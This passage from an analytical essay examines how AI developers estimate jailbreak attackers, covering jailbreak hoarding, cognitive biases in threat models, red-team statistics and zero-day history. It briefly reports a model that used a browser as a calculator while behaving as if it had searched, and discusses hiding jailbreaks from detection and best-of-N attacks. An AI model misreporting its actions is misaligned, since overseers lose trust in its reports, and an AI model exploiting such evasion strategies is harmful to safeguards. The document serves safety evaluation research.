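A rival who knows the same jailbreak has a similar effect. The post's half-life already includes the risk that somebody else discovers the jailbreak, but the post assumes that risk is constant. If a much more capable model comes out, more people will probably look for ways past its safeguards, so the jailbreak may be most likely to fail when its owner wants to use it. Two attackers who suspect each other of having the same jailbreak also have a reason to use it first.

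The result also depends heavily on the assumption that value grows linearly. If value doubled along with capability, an attacker would do best to wait indefinitely if the jailbreak's half-life were longer than 4.3 months, and to use it at once if the half-life were shorter. Someone who needs help with only one task, however, gains nothing by waiting once a model can do it. The post acknowledges that its assumption could be wrong in either direction.

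The post gives too little attention to its assumption that using a jailbreak destroys it. Anthropic says it can often fix a classifier's weakness within one to ten days, but only after finding out about it. An attacker who can use a jailbreak undetected doesn't have to choose between using it now and saving it for later. Attackers therefore have a reason to hold back their best methods when detection is good, and can use them unseen when it is poor. Either way, the developer's records make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

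Many jailbreaks seem to stop working when the model changes. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though it had to stop testing Fable 5 early. But 0DIN could count only the jailbreaks it knew about, and one known only to its finder might last longer. Undisclosed software flaws can stay usable for years, although a program that nobody changes is a poor guide to a classifier that its developer keeps retraining.

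There is little direct evidence that anyone hoards jailbreaks. A well-known researcher said in July 2026 that he was withholding one, but the claim is unverified. The espionage group with the two undergraduates kept a private collection of exploits, and its AI agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Those were flaws in ordinary software rather than ways past an AI model's safeguards, but they show that some people who misuse Claude stockpile secret methods. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic treated publicly circulating universal jailbreaks as the main danger and considered it unlikely that a weapons-maker would rely on a private one.

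Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it for a bounty now instead of waiting for money that may never come. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. But people who collect bounties are not always on the developer's side. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

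The post also argues that attacks could become stronger even if nobody has been holding a method back. Some people have the skills to build very strong jailbreaks but have not tried, because current models are not yet useful enough to them, and they may start as models improve. This seems more plausible than a large secret stockpile, because attackers would need neither patience nor a jailbreak that keeps working for months. There are signs that more capable models attract more determined attackers. One Russian-speaking criminal who used to break into hotel booking platforms switched to AI companies and attacked about thirty of them in four days. Anthropic reports that the attacker wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

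## Does knowing one's own defences distort a judgement about attackers?

A developer has precise figures for its safeguards but a patchy record of attackers. It could still estimate the threat from them fairly if it allowed for what the record leaves out. Psychologists have tested whether people make such allowances, mostly with students as subjects, and have found that people sometimes allow too little and sometimes too much.

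### Gaps in the list

A careful threat model leaves some probability for attacks that nobody has listed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the three researchers' 1978 experiment on how well people allow for unlisted causes. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car won't start into branches. Some students saw six branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The students then estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

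A student who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The students moved very little of it. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did only somewhat better.

| Who estimated | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
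| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%. But the mechanics still moved less than half of what they should have, and only 29 took part.

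The last column shows estimates by people who saw the full tree, not records of real breakdowns, so the experiment proves only that the groups were inconsistent with each other. The people who saw the full tree may have been the ones in error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the same inconsistency among physicians in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. Given a short list of diagnoses for a patient, physicians put about 50% on "none of the above". When a longer list named some of those other diagnoses, they put about 69% on the same set of possibilities. Possibilities seem more likely when they are named, so a developer may give too little weight to an attack it has not listed and too much to one it has described in detail.

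A follow-up study on the cars is more worrying for risk estimates. It found that leaving causes off the tree made people think a car less likely to fail at all, as well as changing the share of failures they assigned to each cause.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also tested whether people are unsure what each branch covers and whether the diagram's credibility matters. Credibility could do more harm in a company, where a threat model carries the security team's authority.

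People who write a threat model are likely to start from the defences they know, with a branch each for getting past the refusal training, the classifiers and the account checks. An attacker who takes a job with a contractor, the route that Anthropic's February report overlooked, fits none of these branches and is grouped under "other".

### Rivals who are also good

In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment on how people allow for the skill of rivals. In each round, players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only a few firms. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and the other entrants each lost $10. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended in others on how well the players did in a quiz or a set of puzzles.

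According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, the entrants together earned an average of $16.87 per round when the ranking was random, but lost $1.56 when it depended on skill. Each extra entrant cost the group $10, so the difference amounts to nearly two more entrants per round. As a group, the entrants lost money in 6% of the random rounds and 42% of the skill rounds.

The excess was larger when players had known before signing up that skill would matter. Those players had volunteered because they thought they were good and, as Collins explains in *Overconfidence*, seem to have overlooked that everyone else had too. Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake reference group neglect. People who attack AI models are self-selected in a similar way. Someone who spends weeks trying to get past a classifier probably has some reason to expect success. A developer that pictures a typical user,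 or even a typical hacker, will underestimate the people who keep trying.

This game is very different from computer security, though. The players were competing for small prizes, and *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) points out that most of the sessions consisted only of men. The direction of the error also depends on how difficult the contest looks. In a later experiment described by Collins, too many people entered industries that looked easy and too few entered those that looked hard.

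*The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions* (Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, 2003) reports six experiments involving course grades, a trivia game and poker. The experiments introduced conditions that would help or hinder all competitors about equally, which should have left everyone's chance of winning much the same. Participants nevertheless felt more likely to win when a condition helped everybody and less likely when it hindered everybody. They were giving their own strengths and weaknesses more weight than their competitors'. Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008) note, for example, that wild cards in poker make players overconfident, although any opponent may get one.

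Moore and Small (2007) explain the reversal without assuming that people are vain. People usually know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Someone who does extremely well on a test can reasonably guess that others did less well, because extreme results are rare. But if the test was easy, the others did well too, so people rank themselves too high on easy tasks and, by the same reasoning, too low on difficult ones. They found that the effect grew when participants got accurate information about their own performance and shrank when they got it about other people's. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to testing whether knowing one's own side distorts a comparison.

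Suppose, for example, that attackers need 100 hours to get past a developer's classifier. The developer rebuilds it with a better model, and tests show that the same attackers would now need 200 hours. But attackers also use the better model, which doubles their speed, so they still need 100 hours. The developer can measure its own improvement but has to guess theirs. If it guesses that they have become only one and a half times as fast, it will expect them to need about 133 hours to get past the classifier.

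A developer that has just watched its classifier fail could instead overestimate attackers. The new model may be unfamiliar to attackers too, but the developer notices its own difficulties and may not think of theirs. These experiments therefore predict that developers will be overconfident mainly when their own results look good, which is also when they are most likely to release a model.

Kruger and Burrus (2004) found that people think they are less likely than the average person to experience rare events, and more likely to experience common ones. A developer might therefore expect catastrophic misuse to involve another developer's model, while worrying too much about everyday jailbreaks of its own.

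### Imagining the other side

People who know little about an opponent may ask what they would do in the opponent's place. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) calls this mirror-imaging and warns against it. In 1977, US intelligence agencies had evidence of an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy it could effectively use a nuclear weapon against. The agencies also failed to predict India's nuclear tests. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed that failure, spoke of an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

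Heuer compares the analyst to a chess player, who sees their own options fairly well but has much more trouble seeing the board as their opponent does. An engineer who has spent months on a classifier might similarly assume that attackers will look for an ingenious jailbreak, because the engineer finds that problem interesting. Attackers could instead use stolen API keys or false names, which don't require any ingenuity.

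These cases are weaker evidence than experiments, because people study them after something has gone wrong. In 1962 an American intelligence estimate wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union would not put strategic weapons in Cuba. Critics accused the analysts of mirror-imaging and half a dozen other faults, but a later CIA article argues that the analysts did not make all of these errors. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* adds that critics who know the outcome underestimate how hard the analysts' task was.

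The examples also make mirror-imaging look more one-sided than it is, because a surprise attack usually leads to an inquiry, while a false alarm often doesn't. An engineer who pictures attackers as fellow engineers may also greatly overestimate an amateur's skill and patience. Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only option when analysts have no insight into the other side, but says they should put little confidence in the result. Trying harder to see the opponent's point of view is not a sure remedy. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how the United States and China perceive each other, warns that this has risks of its own.

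The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes a related mistake that people make when they test their own work. He writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can create "an algorithm that he himself can't break", and the mistake is to treat this as evidence that nobody else can break it. A designer who overlooked a weakness while building a system may well overlook it again while attacking it. Schneier traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who noticed in 1864 that people with even a slight knowledge of deciphering were convinced they could invent an unbreakable cipher.

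Schneier calls this an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overrate themselves because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. This effect cannot be the whole explanation, because he says the remark also applies to the best cryptographers. Even if they judge themselves honestly, their own failed attacks reveal little about what attackers who know other methods could do.

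Surviving a few attacks does not show that a defence is secure. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagines an engineer whose first three bridges collapsed and whose fourth has stood for a month, which is too little evidence to call it safe. He recommends that ciphers face years of attacks by the best cryptographers. AI developers follow part of this advice when they hire outside red teams and pay bounties. But a developer that keeps retraining its classifiers replaces each one before experts have had years to attack it.

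### Reasons to expect too much of attackers

Most people would rather bet on a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even when they can choose which colour to bet on and so have no reason to expect worse odds from the unknown bag. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995) that it depends heavily on whether people compare the two bags. Students who considered both bags would pay about $24 for a chance to win $100 from the known bag, but only about $15 for the unknown one. Students who considered only one bag would pay about $18, whichever bag it was.

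People seem to be most wary of their ignorance when they can compare it with something they know better. A developer's detailed knowledge of its safeguards could therefore make it more careful about attackers, but only if someone considers the two together. If one team reports that a classifier blocks 99% of a known attack, and nobody compares that figure with the guess about unknown attackers, people may never notice how much less they know about the attackers.

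Ambiguity aversion also changes people's choices without necessarily changing their beliefs. The students could avoid the unknown bag without thinking it held fewer winning balls. A developer might likewise delay a release or block more requests without changing its estimate of attackers. The aversion can reverse when people feel competent, since some prefer an uncertain bet in their own field to a lottery with known odds. A security engineer asked to bet on the company's own safeguards may have the same preference.

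Vividness raises estimates of a danger more directly. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated how many Americans die of various causes each year. They guessed 183 for botulism, which killed 2, and 564 for tornadoes, which killed 99, but only 1,476 for diabetes, which killed nearly 39,000. Dramatic deaths come to mind easily and get more newspaper coverage. Even discussing a rare danger can make it seem more likely. Staff who spend their days on scenarios about AI-designed pandemics could therefore overestimate the risk of one.

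Relying on memory can also make people underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. Slovic and colleagues cite research finding that people living on flood plains tended to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the worst possible. A security team could similarly worry too much about a repeat of last year's most famous attack and too little about a larger one.

Some people exaggerate threats as a matter of policy. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, a 2010 essay about terrorism, Schneier objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, because people who do this ignore the drawbacks of their precautions. But in *Cryptography, Security and the Future* (1997), he had told designers that "it's always better to assume the worst" and that they should assume their adversaries are better than they really are.

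The two essays are easier to reconcile if one considers who bears the burden of a safety margin. A stronger cipher usually inconveniences its users very little, while measures against terrorism can disrupt many people's lives. An AI classifier falls somewhere in between, since a wider margin blocks more honest users.

### Who gains from a high or low estimate

Underestimating attackers can also serve a developer's interests. A high estimate could force it to delay a model's release, pay for more security or add filters that annoy its customers. After an attack, critics could cite a high estimate as proof that the company knew of the danger.

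A hopeful team can underestimate risk without anyone lying. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketch multiplies several expert guesses, each with a wide range of defensible values. If the team chooses values that lower the result by 30% at each of three steps, the estimated risk falls by about two-thirds, and a reviewer might find every choice reasonable.

Security vendors gain from high estimates of the threat because frightened customers buy more protection. Government agencies may also prefer high estimates, since the public blames them more readily for missing an attack than for predicting one that never came, and a serious threat helps to justify a budget. A developer's rivals can benefit if customers or regulators think its model is dangerous. Developers have mixed motives, because a report of a spectacular attack also advertises what the model can do.

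Exaggerated claims about attacks are easy to find in cryptography. Schneier criticises a company, Crown Sterling, which claimed that patterns in prime numbers let it break RSA, a widely used encryption method. The company refused to publish its results, saying that publication would be irresponsible. Outsiders cannot easily tell such an excuse from a genuine reason for secrecy, and AI companies also withhold the details of jailbreaks.

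These interests do not necessarily cancel out. The company that writes the risk assessment wants to release the model, while vendors, rivals and agencies mostly influence the company from outside. A developer that knows vendors exaggerate may discount a true warning. But its own security staff have reasons to stress the threat, and a successful attack could cost the company far more than a delay. The balance of these pressures probably differs between companies, and may change within one company as a release date approaches.

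### From students to security teams

No published study appears to compare AI developers' estimates of attackers with known answers. Research on how accurately security professionals judge their own uncertainty also seems scarce. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the strongest attackers, so some of them must have been wrong, but we can't tell from their disagreement whether they mostly overestimated or underestimated those attackers.

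Experts in other fields are often too sure of themselves. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none contained it. In other experiments, people of various backgrounds gave ranges they thought had a 98% chance of containing the answer, but between 20% and 50% of the answers fell outside.

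A range that is too narrow can be too high or too low, so this kind of overconfidence is not the same as optimism. In practice, it becomes optimism when a developer already believes its safeguards are strong enough.

Practice helps experts mainly when they find out whether they were right. Heuer observes that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback, and that even when a prediction comes true, they often cannot tell whether it was for the reasons they gave. A security team quickly finds out when its classifier blocks an innocent customer, but it may never learn that an attacker got through. Even mechanics, who regularly find out why a car wouldn't start, gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had.

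However, the students in these experiments worked with little preparation on problems that hardly mattered to them. A security team has weeks to work, colleagues who can object, and paid outsiders who look for omissions. In a later fault-tree study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors, although they still did not allow fully for the branches missing from the tree. Review procedures may reduce the errors further. Heuer describes a CIA office that had analysts from other branches review each report, because close colleagues were likely to share the same assumptions.

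The fault-tree result probably applies best to AI developers, since it appeared among working experts and does not depend on a game or a prize. The competition experiments are weaker evidence because the direction of the error depends on how difficult the task is. Together, these results suggest that developers are more likely to underestimate routes of attack they have not listed than attackers they have named and discussed at length. They could easily overestimate a state intelligence service or a would-be bioterrorist that their threat model already covers in detail.

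## What can a test tell about attackers stronger than the testers?

A developer can pay people to attack its safeguards and count how often they succeed, so it doesn't have to rely on judgement alone. If nobody succeeds, how reassuring that should be depends on how long the testers tried and how they compare with the people who will attack the model after its release.

### A test that finds nothing

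Suppose testers have a chance p of finding a universal jailbreak in any given hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in n hours is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if testers find nothing in n hours, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the "rule of three". If p were higher than that, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a jailbreak.

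A red team that finds nothing in 1,000 hours, about the length of a bug bounty on Claude Fable 5, can rule out rates above roughly one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. If the true rate is one per 10,000 hours, the test had about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of finding nothing. At that rate, attackers who together spend 100,000 hours on the model after its release can expect to find ten.

The developer's error depends on which number it uses. If it treats "none found" as "none exist", it expects attackers to find no jailbreaks. If it uses the upper bound, it has to allow for 300, thirty times too many. The arithmetic doesn't favour low estimates, but people who read a clean test as a rate of zero will always estimate too low. To lower the upper bound to one jailbreak per 10,000 hours, testers would have to work 30,000 hours without a success, or about 15 years full-time for one person.

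*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, which are fixed lists of harmful requests. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. The table shows how likely models with different true failure rates are to pass a test without any failures.

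| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. That is enough to reliably catch a model that fails once in 100 requests, but most models that fail once in 10,000 would pass.

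A test without failures is strong evidence when failures would be common. Suppose someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, they should give the higher rate only about a 7% probability. If the two candidates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless, but concludes that no affordable benchmark is enough for very rare failures and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

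### What counts as one attempt

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a person looking for a jailbreak learns from each failure. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A developer that counts every prompt separately will get a far smaller upper bound than its test justifies.

Suppose twenty testers spend 50 hours each trying to find a jailbreak, and all of them fail. Their failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 14% per campaign. For attackers who also stop after 50 hours, this agrees with the bound based on 1,000 hours. But if the easiest jailbreak takes 200 hours of accumulated learning, no number of 50-hour campaigns would find it, while one attacker working 40 hours a week could find it in five weeks. The 1,000-hour total seems to cover such an attacker only because it combines the time of twenty people.

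Prompts on a benchmark are not fully independent either, since their writers often produce many variations on one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a test set is only about as informative as a set of unrelated prompts 29% of its size. The 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 150, and the upper bound would rise from under 0.6% to roughly 2%.

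Skilled testers can make up for a small number of tests. Suppose a red team's campaigns succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine, which would raise a 50% chance to 90%. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the team succeeded 85% of the time against safe models, and still 90% against unsafe ones, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one does in the first case.

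To know which kind of team it has, a developer must first have the team attack a model with known vulnerabilities. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Even this check covers only weaknesses that somebody has already found, so a team could pass it easily and still miss weaknesses that a better attacker would find.

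### The fastest one per cent

So far every attacker has had the same chance per hour. Suppose instead that 1% of attackers are a hundred times faster than the rest, and that a developer recruits 50 testers at random from the same population. The chance that none of the testers is a fast one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The developer would need 299 testers to be 95% sure of including at least one fast one.

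Including one fast tester may not be enough. If ordinary people need 10,000 hours on average to succeed and fast ones need 100, a fast tester who works for 20 hours has only an 18% chance.

How large an error this causes depends on what the developer wants to know. If all attackers put in equal time, the fast 1% find about half of the jailbreaks, so a team without them underestimates the total rate by a factor of two, which is a small error by the standards of this subject. The error is larger if talented people spend more time on attacks than others do, which seems likely. But the same team overestimates by a factor of 100 how long one of the fast attackers would need to jailbreak the model.

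Developers hire testers who apply, sign contracts and follow rules, rather than drawing them from the population of attackers. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the attackers' success rate unless there is some reason to think the two groups are alike. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that fails only on requests that testers almost never make and attackers almost always make. Such a model can pass any test and still fail under nearly every attack. Kaur also compared two standard benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. However, most of those users weren't trying to attack anything, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

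The safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketch includes the claim that members of the red team are "more competent on average" than novices who want to misuse the model. To support this, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and gives them at least the resources a novice would have. This is a reasonable way to cover novices who work alone, but it is less convincing for universal jailbreaks, because a novice can use one that somebody else found. The red team then has to match the best person who might share a method, and a higher average doesn't guarantee that. For example, if the fastest 1% of attackers are at least a hundred times faster than an ordinary attacker, they are still at least fifty times faster than testers who work at twice the ordinary speed.

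Clymer and colleagues partly allow for attackers stronger than the testers. They expect more people to look for jailbreaks after release, so they keep the red team working and let it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Searching and buying turn up only the methods that attackers share or sell.

### Why the average attacker misleads

For simplicity, a developer may test its safeguards against a typical attacker. Suppose the safeguards fail 0.1% of the time against nine attackers out of ten, and 50% of the time against the strongest tenth. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is fifty times the rate against the typical attacker. Testing only against the strongest tenth would overestimate the average tenfold.

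Using an attacker of average skill, instead of the most common kind, doesn't solve the problem. Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages, explains why. Let f(x) be the chance that an attacker of skill x succeeds. If the curve of f bends upwards, so that each extra unit of skill adds more than the last, then

average of f(x) ≥ f(average of x).

If each increase in skill raises the chance of success by more than the last, strong attackers gain more from their extra skill than weak ones lose from their lack of it. A varied group then succeeds more often than a uniform group with the same average skill, so judging the risk by the average attacker underestimates it. If each increase adds less than the last, judging by the average attacker overestimates the risk.

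In practice, a curve of attackers' success against their ability may bend upwards in one part and downwards in another. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models attack other AI models in more than 600 pairings. They measured each model's ability with a general test of knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, the attackers' success followed an S-shaped curve as their ability rose relative to the target's. The curve bends upwards at the bottom, where attackers mostly fail, and downwards at the top, where they mostly succeed.

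The next table uses an invented curve of this shape, f(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the attacker's advantage over the safeguard. Half of the attackers are three units above average and half are three units below.

| Safeguard | Weaker half succeeds | Stronger half succeeds | An attacker of average skill succeeds | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (average g = −4) | 0.1% | 27% | 1.8% | 13.5% |
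| Weak (average g = 4) | 73% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 86.5% |

Estimating risk from the average attacker understates it by a factor of more than seven for the strong safeguard and slightly overstates it for the weak one. Developers mostly release models whose safeguards seem strong, so they are usually working at the bottom of the curve, where this method understates risk. They can therefore underestimate attackers even without optimism or commercial pressure.

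The S-shaped curve might also help predict the success of attackers stronger than any available tester. A developer could attack its model with a series of testers of increasing ability, fit a curve to their results and extend it. Panfilov and colleagues found that a curve fitted to one family of open-weight models closely matched the results for newer models from Google and OpenAI. But four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their general ability would have predicted. A developer near the steep part of the curve could also badly misjudge its risk if it made a small mistake about how skilled its strongest attackers are.

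In the same study, attackers' success fell quickly once the target was more capable than they were. Panfilov and colleagues therefore forecast that human attackers whose ability stays fixed will become less effective against future models. But attackers can also use newer models, and the researchers warn that better open-weight models put systems already in use at greater risk.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

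When testers do find flaws, a developer can use the overlap between teams' findings to estimate how many they missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, there are about 50 in total. The teams found 29 different flaws between them, so they missed about 21. The general estimate of the total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap. A version corrected for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 47.

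The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real flaws differ, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. This makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. For example, the same lists could come from 70 flaws:

| | Flaws that exist | Found by the first team | Found by the second team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
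| Hard | 60 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

In this case 41 flaws remain unseen, almost twice the formula's estimate. Another hundred flaws that neither team had the skill to find would not change the lists. Capture-recapture can therefore estimate how many flaws the teams missed for lack of time, but not how many for lack of skill.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams agree to work on different parts of the system, because they will then find few flaws in common. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that wrongly assuming equal chances of capture can bias the result "in arbitrary ways".

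Software engineers have tested the method on documents with a known number of flaws. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents and had professionals inspect the documents. An AI developer could likewise plant weaknesses in a test copy of its safeguards and count how many its red team finds, but it could plant only the kinds of weakness it already knows about.

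### From a small test to millions of requests

Counting failures wastes information, because a request that a model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 almost always looks safe in a single trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated a failure probability p for each request and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted that line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to predict the failure probability of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

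When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest request were also within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The choice of curve can therefore determine whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

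Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers, and drew both the small test set and the larger set of attempts from the same source. Their forecasts cover many more attempts by the same kind of attacker, but not attempts by a stronger one.

Attackers can also keep repeating the same request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400, if the attempts are independent. But the software that judges whether an answer is harmful sometimes flags harmless ones, and these false alarms accumulate in the same way, so a test with many attempts can overstate attackers' success.

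Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted what share would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The obvious method treats each observed success rate as exact, so it predicts that a request that failed 100 times will always fail. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, this method's predictions were 12 percentage points too low on average and never too high. In one case it predicted 77% when the true figure was 93%.

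Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.7 points by estimating how widely success rates vary between requests. Their formula is

share still blocked after N attempts ≈ share still blocked after n attempts × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α comes from the spread of success rates across requests. When many requests almost never succeed, α is small, and extra attempts raise the attacker's success only slowly. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that attack success does not follow a fixed power law, the formula such forecasts often use. It also found that a test set of only 400 requests limits most of the fits. Extending a curve to millions of attempts is therefore much riskier than extending it to 1,000.

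OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its models would break the rules with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the replies that broke the rules. For several GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers think most of that error arose because their simulation differed from the real product.

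They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies after release. By their calculation, they could reliably notice one only if it occurred at least three times in 100,000 replies. They add that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of missing it is about 90%, the same as for the 1,000-hour test above.

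A developer can find rarer failures by searching in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues start with random prompts, keep those that produce the worst answers, search for similar prompts that do even worse, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach failures with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 tests, they could estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But the estimates varied substantially with the starting mix of prompts, and a developer that does not know attackers' methods cannot specify the mix they will use.

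## What has cybersecurity learned about attackers who stayed hidden?

Tests reveal little about attackers who differ from the testers. Computer security has another source of evidence, because hidden attacks are sometimes discovered years later, and researchers can then work out how long they had been going on. Defenders have badly underestimated some attackers, but they have also spent a lot of effort on attacks that rarely happen.

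### How long a flaw stays secret

When attackers exploit a flaw that nobody has disclosed, there is no fix to install and antivirus software doesn't recognise the attack. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found a way to look for these zero-day attacks in past data, in a 2012 study that they summarised in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013). The antivirus company Symantec had kept a record of about 300 million different files that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008, including files that nobody had known were malicious. Bilge and Dumitraş started with flaws that had become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and checked when each file first appeared in the record. If a computer had downloaded one before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

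"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Eleven of them had not previously been linked to such zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers, which helps explain why they went unnoticed. But the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

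Bilge and Dumitraş treat their attack durations as lower bounds, since some attacks may have begun before the archive did. Their search also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some used in attacks through websites or by malware that keeps changing its form.

Comparing two lists, a method called capture-recapture, gives a rough estimate of how many zero-days everyone missed. Symantec's analysts had reported 43 for the same years, and about seven of the 18 that the automatic search found were already known. If the two lists were independent, the total would be 43 × 18 / 7, or about 110, twice the 54 that somebody had found. The true number could be lower, because the analysts could find kinds of attack that the automatic search could not, which reduced the overlap and raised the estimate. It could also be higher, because a flaw that never became public could not appear on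 either list.

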